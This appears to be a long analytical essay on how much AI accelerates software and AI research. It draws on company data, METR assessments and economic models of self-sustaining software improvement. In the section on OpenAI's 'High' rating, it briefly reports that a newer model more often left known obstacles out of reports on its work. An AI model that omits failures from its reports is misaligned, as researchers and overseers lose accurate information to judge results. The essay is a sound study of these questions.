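The extra code had to go through review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviewers left written comments on only 21%, down from 39%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The company did not later reverse a larger share of changes, but this measure wouldn't reveal subtle faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

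Demirer and colleagues studied the whole path from writing code to getting it to users. They used GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools.

| What they counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
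|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. As in the study by He and colleagues, people chose whether to adopt, so careful matching can't remove every difference between the groups. Still, such differences could not easily explain the steady decline down the table. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in major app stores but no increase in total use of new apps. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

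### Amdahl's law

The gap between commits and releases is roughly what one should expect if AI speeds up only part of the job. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the underlying point in 1967 about machines with several processors. If a share p of some work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that writing code is 40% of the work of producing software, and that machines make it instantaneous. Then s is infinite, the term p/s disappears, and the whole job goes 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. The other 60% still takes as long as it did before.

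If writing code became 2.8 times as fast, to match the rise in commits, the same formula would give an overall speedup of 1.35, close to the 1.3 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for releases. The match is partly luck, because the 40% is only an illustration and commits are a rough measure of how fast people write code. But the smaller rise in releases can be explained without assuming that most of the extra code is worthless.

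Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but in practice it may not. When faster writing creates more work for reviewers, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, the overall gain is smaller than the formula gives. Agents can also take over some of the other work. If writing and reviewing together made up 70% of the job and both became instantaneous, the limit on the speedup would rise from 1.67 to 3.33. Companies can already remove human reviewers, but this helps only if the agents' reviews are good enough to prevent faults that people would later spend time finding.

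## How much AI systems contribute to AI research

Premise 5 is that machines can take over software progress, including improvements to AI. The closest measurements come from inside AI companies, which build coding agents, use them heavily and record the results.

A research team that wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations must first decide that the problem deserves a month of work and come up with an idea, perhaps a new kind of training exercise. The team then writes code to produce the exercises, trains several small models with and without them, and judges whether the improvement is real and will carry over to a much larger model. In late 2026, AI systems at one leading company were writing most of the code and running many of the experiments. They contributed some ideas, but people still chose nearly all the questions and decided which results to trust.

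Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the systems they describe. Outsiders can rarely check these figures, and each depends heavily on what the company decided to count.

### Writing the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code as of May 2026, according to company records. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The records don't capture all of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include code generated by other software, so people typed less than a fifth of the total. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

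Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

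OpenAI estimates how often agents complete whole tasks without help. In the November 2026 edition of its *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The technology site iXBT, in a Russian article titled *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, reports a 29% success rate for building the environments used to train and test models.

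These low rates are compatible with Anthropic's 80% figure. An agent that writes 90% of a program but needs a person to find its mistake has failed to do the task alone, yet it still adds a lot to the share of machine-written code.

Agents also do some of the reviewing at Anthropic, where Claude reads proposed code changes before anyone merges them. When the company ran this automated review on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on its website. Anthropic reports that human review has become a new bottleneck.

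### Running experiments

Machines do best at experiments when someone has already set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

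Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 does not measure a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much waste the starting code contained. A company that pays millions for a training run has usually removed much of that waste already. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

Google's AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent, improved code that was already in heavy use. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic scorer tests each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, cite Google's report of a 23% speed-up in an important kernel for training its Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that does one heavily repeated calculation on a chip. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for scheduling jobs,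 which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

Google could put both improvements to use at once, and 0.7% of its computing is a lot. But a faster kernel speeds up only part of training. If the kernel had taken up 5% of the time, making it 23% faster would shorten the run by about 1%. OpenAI claims a larger effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. It says the model "helped" improve the software that serves its models to customers and cut the cost of serving them by 20%. It is unclear from the word "helped" how much of this the engineers did.

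Much of the daily work of running experiments is starting training runs and noticing when they go wrong. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involved launching them. Agents can also diagnose failures. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little background. Claude tested one setting after another and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours, when a person was expected to need two or three days.

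### Picking the low apples

Agents can now improve code that experts have worked on for years, but they haven't replaced the experts. Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain this by comparing research to picking apples, with agents as robots that pick quickly but can reach only the lower branches.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a copy of the small language model GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One of the most fundamental improvements was Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which reduced the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers of much larger models later adopted it.

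AI systems helped set four of the recent records. One system replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library and saved about 1.2%. Another combined two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%. People also set some records with shallow changes, such as upgrading a library, but Cunningham and Shetty give no example of an AI system finding anything like Muon.

Their model works as follows. Let λ be the share of possible improvements that an agent can reach. People can find any of them, at rate r_H, and agents can find only the reachable ones, at rate r_A. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, then

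share remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

The left-hand term is for the low apples, which both can pick, and the other is for the high apples, which only people can.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and agents can reach 60 of them. Let one unit of money pay for a week of a researcher's time, and set r_A at 1 and r_H at 0.1. Agents find about 38 improvements with the first unit, whereas a person would find between 9 and 10, so the agents look four times as productive. But agents find only 14 with the second unit and 5 with the third, because few of the improvements they can reach are left. With a fourth unit, agents would find about 2 and a person about 4, so that unit is better spent on a person.

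With these numbers, agents working alone can find at most 60 improvements, however much anyone spends on them. People working alone would pass that total after a little over nine units. Short tests and unoptimised code therefore favour agents, which may explain part of the 52-fold result at Anthropic.

The model also implies that two agents do not contribute twice as much as one. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could improve a well-studied algorithm about as much as a week of professional work would, although elsewhere in the same note they say about a month. In the model, running the agent again does not add another week or month. Each new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, and then people continue at their old rate until a more capable generation arrives.

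The apple-picking model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Agents help people work faster as well as finding improvements on their own. A person's discovery can also create new easy improvements, just as a new engine design gives mechanics new parts to adjust. And if new models arrive every few months and each can find harder improvements than the last, the separate jumps will look like steady progress. The apple-picking model explains well why agents have made real improvements and then stalled, but it doesn't show how much further later agents will get.

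### What agents finish without help

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), this means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't state how often the system has to succeed. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that someone still had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

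In its November update, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates itself. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

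The company warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if they gave better agents harder work, but overstates it if they learned which jobs suit agents and delegated only those.

Anthropic reports a much higher figure, a 76% success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up by 50 percentage points in six months. It counts a session as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. Because the two companies measure different things, their figures can't be used to tell which has the better agents.

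Naam estimated from OpenAI's data that the longest tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are about 16 minutes long, even after he raised the success rates to allow for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Data that Google published about its own agents gave about nine minutes. Both estimates are compatible with OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because success declines gradually as tasks get longer.

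Whether a 46% success rate is useful depends on how much effort it takes to find the failures. A researcher can start four agents on four problems and discard the bad results if she can recognise them quickly. But OpenAI's staff report that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

OpenAI's researchers value coding agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's public prices. These figures are good evidence that agents are useful to researchers, but they aren't evidence that agents can do research without researchers.

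### OpenAI's "High" rating

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model available outside the company that it rated "High" for AI self-improvement. The rating comes from its Preparedness Framework, which defines when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. The next level, "Critical", is for models that can fully automate AI research or make it several times faster.

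High therefore describes how much a model helps people who are still doing research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports an internal poll that made a similar comparison, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the five tests it used:

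- In Internal Research Debugging, the model receives code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to identify the cause.
- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a kernel that has to run faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip and produce the same output.
- In NanoGPT, it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it improves an already trained model at a specified task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
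- In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on data from a competition, and OpenAI compares the resulting predictions with reference solutions.

Mowshowitz calls the improvement on NanoGPT a "huge jump". He doesn't think the five tests give a complete picture, but finds them adequate when combined with experience of using the model inside OpenAI.

The five tests cover debugging, coding and running experiments well, but they all give the model its goal, so a model could get a perfect score without ever deciding which problem to study. OpenAI also found that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This matters a great deal in research, because a report that omits the fact that half the runs crashed can make a poor idea look good.

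### Having ideas

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents proposed and tested their own ideas on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

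The agents designed all of their experiments, so this is better evidence of creativity than a debugging test would be. But two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which let the agents quickly check whether each idea worked. Anthropic also says the result did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those it sells.

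OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining attributed every main idea to a person. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but had only begun to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the main ideas to people.

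These are recollections, and people are often unsure where an idea came from even when they work only with other people. The difference between the two models is small but interesting, because Cunningham and Shetty expected agents to have the most difficulty with pretraining. A change that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it properly is slow and expensive.

### Two research projects from start to finish

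In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues, most of the core team at Princeton, tested whether agents could do an entire research project without being given a score to improve. They asked the researchers behind two forthcoming AI papers for their main research questions. Agents then had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer the same questions and write their own papers. Because the originals were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

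The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed them, but the agents soon gave these up based on poor or artificial data. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

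The agents responded poorly to criticism. They used AI reviewers to check their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. A good researcher might have run a new experiment in response, but the agents only added caveats to their existing results.

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that machines had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But many of the failures were clear in the logs, which the team spent more than a hundred hours reading. Ignoring explicit instructions on how long to explore, for example, is a failure regardless of what a reviewer thinks of the paper.

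### Research judgement

The main objection to premise 5 is that choosing what to work on matters more than everything machines do well. Researchers call this ability judgement or taste.

Anthropic has tried to measure one part of this contribution, which is how well models choose the next step in research. It searched its staff's sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better. Anthropic's best model as of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model as of April 2026 won 64%.

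Anthropic chose moments at which its researchers had gone wrong, so this result does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one decision in five, a model whose suggestions were preferred at 64% of those decisions and 20% of the rest would be preferred at about 29% of all decisions.

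The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of progress, since the models were tested on the same moments. A researcher could also benefit from a second opinion that was usually worse than her own, as long as she could tell when it was better. This would not apply if the model made every decision.

Anthropic gives two reasons why machines' weak judgement may not hold AI research back much. One is that ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The other is that people who no longer have to write code can direct many more projects, so research would go faster even if machines never learned to choose projects well.

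I find the second reason stronger, because routine progress needs judgement too. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an agent make changes to the code for training a small language model. It tried about 700 in two days and found about 20 helpful ones that Karpathy had not found himself. Together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Only about one attempt in 35 succeeded, but the agent could make that many because each took about five minutes. If an experiment takes a month and thousands of chips, a team can't try 700 changes and has to judge which few are likely to help.

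Machines might still learn to make those guesses. Anthropic points out that language models once failed at explaining jokes and later became good at it. An OpenAI pretraining researcher thought he was still better than the agents at recognising promising ideas, but had no confidence that this would last. But training by trial and error needs a score, and it takes months or years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Progress on small decisions with quick results is therefore weaker evidence about these large ones. The objection is right about what agents lacked in 2026, but nobody has shown that the limitation is permanent.

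### Whether AI research has become faster

If machines do much more of the work, research should speed up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

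In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. It let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On an index that combines many benchmark results into one number, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR estimated the speed-up at a factor of about 2, and thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

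Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also found that Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions were still small.

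This is the best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but there are serious reasons for caution. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

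The index may be misleading because its tasks have results that are easy to check, and agents improve fastest at such tasks. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Naam argues that Anthropic's public models were partly catching up with competitors, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one of those inputs, the growth of training compute, which leaves others such as computing power for experiments, additional staff and more data.

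Anthropic as a whole sped up far less than its employees thought they had individually. In informal polls, people using the company's best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the work that AI didn't speed up would limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes. If half of the work went 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, research would go about 1.8 times as fast.

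OpenAI's figures show an even larger gap between use and results. Between May and October 2026, its agents' daily working time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. Yet iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates that the whole field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions of the index aren't strictly comparable, and a yearly average would hide most of a change that began in the summer.

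A more direct measure of pretraining is how accurately a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Progress accelerated steeply in 2026. But according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

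## Whether software that improves itself would keep accelerating

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in late 2026 as they had been a year earlier. Progress could stay at that speed, or slow down again once AI systems have found the easier improvements. Good expected it to keep speeding up, but he overlooked that each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI systems improve faster than further improvements become harder to find.

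### The bootstrap fallacy

Many earlier AI researchers had seen self-improving programs stall and concluded that they always would. They called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces this view to fifty years of failed attempts. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, listed self-improvement as a topic. The programs that came closest were Douglas Lenat's AM, which searched for interesting mathematical concepts, and his later Eurisko. Both seemed to work well at first but then found little that was new.

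Hall also gives two general arguments for the view. The first is that no known intelligence improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, but none will ever build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee, and people don't become exponentially cleverer either. The second is that any learner fast enough to be useful will be limited, because learning quickly requires strong inductive biases, which narrow the range of things a system can learn.

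Hall finds the example of science more convincing than either argument. A single scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but the scientific community has replaced one framework after another, with no sign of a limit to what it can learn. If engineers can build one machine as intelligent as a person, they can build many and run them as a scientific community.

Science is good evidence against a fixed ceiling, but not for acceleration, because scientists' resources have grown. There are far more scientists than a century ago, and they have much better equipment. A community of constant size might keep learning forever but learn less each year. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly the work gets harder, and economists have a model for that.

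### A model of research that gets harder

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe innovation in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as less computing power is needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computing power, A doubles. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

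The model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more progress in a year, the elasticity of progress to researchers is 0.5. Let L be the amount of research labour. In suitable units,

dA/dt = L^λ A^φ.

The left side is the rate of improvement. The exponent λ is the elasticity of that rate to research labour, and is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ is the rate's elasticity to the efficiency already reached. When φ is below 1, a constant staff achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains.

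AI adds a feedback loop, because more efficient algorithms give better AI systems, and these do some of the research. L then depends on A. The total elasticity of the rate of improvement to A, written E, has to count both routes:

E = φ + λ × (elasticity of research labour to A).

If outside inputs stay fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(E − 1), where E is the total elasticity. Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining only if E is greater than 1. If E equals 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant, and if E is below 1, it falls as A rises.

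If φ is 0.2 and AI does all the research, with the amount of AI labour proportional to A, then E is 0.2 + λ. If λ is 0.4, E is 0.6, and after A has risen tenfold, its growth rate has fallen to 10^(−0.4), or 40%, of its starting value. If λ is 1, E is 1.2, and after the same tenfold rise, the growth rate has increased to 158% of its starting value. Full automation therefore leads to accelerating growth only in the second case.

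### Returns to software research

Rearranging the condition for the fully automated case, φ + λ > 1, gives λ/(1 − φ) > 1. The fraction on the left is the return to research, usually written r, which is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles during steady growth. Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or φ. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort also grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

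Evidence from most industries is discouraging. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined fields from agriculture to semiconductors in 2020 and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as showing that φ was well below 1 and that steady growth required an ever larger research effort. The same is probably true of AI research done only by people. But software research, unlike farming research, produces programs that can do some of the next round of research.

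Most estimates for language models start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it found that the amount of computing power a model needed to do equally well fell by half about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.7 times a year. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have recently grown about 2.4 times a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives a return of about 1.15, just high enough for acceleration. But the two growth rates come from different periods, and staff are only one part of research effort.

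*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, made this comparison for several areas of AI and computer science. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration through better software alone, with the supply of chips fixed. Eth and Davidson concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, and estimated the return at between 1 and 4.

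Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, compares this range with narrower studies. The table shows three of their results and his own.

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

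Three of the four ranges include 1, so they are consistent with either acceleration or slowdown. The exception is the range for language models, but its estimate of 1.89 depends on a single number for research effort and another for efficiency. A modest error in either could change the estimate substantially.

### Two conditions instead of one

The usual model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

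Progress accelerates in his model only if AI gets sufficiently cheaper to run and learns enough new tasks. If it gets much cheaper but can't take on new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If it learns new tasks but gets no cheaper, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and uses METR's tasks to estimate how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that he attributes to better software, because the rest came from more computing power. The resulting return to capability is 3.45, well above 1, while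 the return to efficiency is 1.07.

He then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, but he warns that this is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and learning its true value would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether acceleration happens.

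The high return to capability is uncertain because METR's tasks don't include choosing a research direction. If the remaining human work consists mostly of such choices, each doubling of the horizon on METR's tasks may automate much less than 60% of it.

### Simulating a software intelligence explosion

A return above 1 doesn't determine how fast or how far progress would go. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what might happen after an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the company's research labour by 900 while its computing power stays fixed.

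Their simulation has three main inputs. The first is how much faster software progress becomes at the start, with a range of 2 to 32 times and a median of 8. The second is the return to research, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guess that training could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient (6 to 16 powers of ten). In the simulation, the return to research falls to zero as software approaches the limit.

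Davidson and Houlden assume that software and computing power have each contributed half of recent AI progress, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. They estimate a 60% chance that software alone would produce three years of overall progress within one year, and a 20% chance that it would produce ten.

The 60% figure is not evidence that acceleration would sustain itself, because the median speed-up alone would be enough to fit three years of progress into one. If software progress became 8 times as fast and stayed at that speed, six years of progress would take nine months. Ten years of progress in one is a much stronger result, because it usually requires favourable returns to last through many doublings.

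The initial speed-up is also uncertain. In a survey that Davidson and Houlden use, five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. Their estimates of the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, multiplied out to 14 times. Nobody has seen a laboratory with 900 times the research labour and no extra chips. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

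### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI already contributes enough to its own improvement. They measure capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Their calibration, from September 2026, multiplies three quantities and checks whether the product exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

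They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Across the models in Epoch's data, multiplying training computing power by e (about 2.72) goes with a gain of about 6.5 points, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. If better algorithms work just like extra computing power, doubling algorithmic efficiency would also add about 4.5 points.

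With a return of 1, doubling efficiency requires doubling research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again. If the gain is spread evenly, each point must raise research productivity by about 15% (ln 2 ÷ 4.5).

The estimate of the actual gain uses the fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers. The gain per point is therefore ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9%. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%, so the feedback dies away. To reach 15% a point over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

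Later informal polls at Anthropic, which averaged a productivity gain of about 12 times, don't show that the company crossed the threshold. The newer models also score higher on the index, so the gain needed by then would be more than 12 times.

All the inputs are weak. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, and they were describing Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to count the 16 points. Their productivity is also only part of total research effort, since experiments need computing power. Correcting for the overestimate and for computing power would lower the 9% figure and strengthen the conclusion that acceleration wasn't yet sustaining itself.

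The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that all improvements to AI software together raise efficiency tenfold each year, rather than threefold. With that rate and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a threshold of about 7%, so the observed 9% would be enough. With the rate of 1.5 times a year that they cite for training small models, the threshold is about 42%.

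Research effort may also have grown faster than the threefold a year they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than they assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

Finally, 9% is an average, and the most recent points probably raised productivity more than the earlier ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the recent gain would be 17% a point, which is above the threshold, even though the average over all 16 would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calibration is useful mainly because it shows what companies would need to measure.

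### When experiments run short

Research also needs computing power to test ideas, and no number of automated researchers can supply more chips. Whether this becomes a bottleneck depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

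F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, experiments stay fixed, and research labour rises a hundredfold. The table shows how much research effort increases, and how much it could increase with unlimited labour.

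| Elasticity of substitution σ | Gain from 100 times the labour | Gain from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, the extra researchers soon spend almost all their time waiting for results. For any σ below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and acceleration can continue only if φ is above 1, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier. In that case a fixed number of human researchers would already have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, continued acceleration requires φ + λ > 1, as in the model without a shortage of experiments. If σ is exactly 1, it requires φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, which is harder to meet.

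Still, a σ below 1 doesn't mean that the limit is close. If σ is 0.9, research effort could grow 512-fold before reaching it, so the size of σ matters as well as which side of 1 it falls on.

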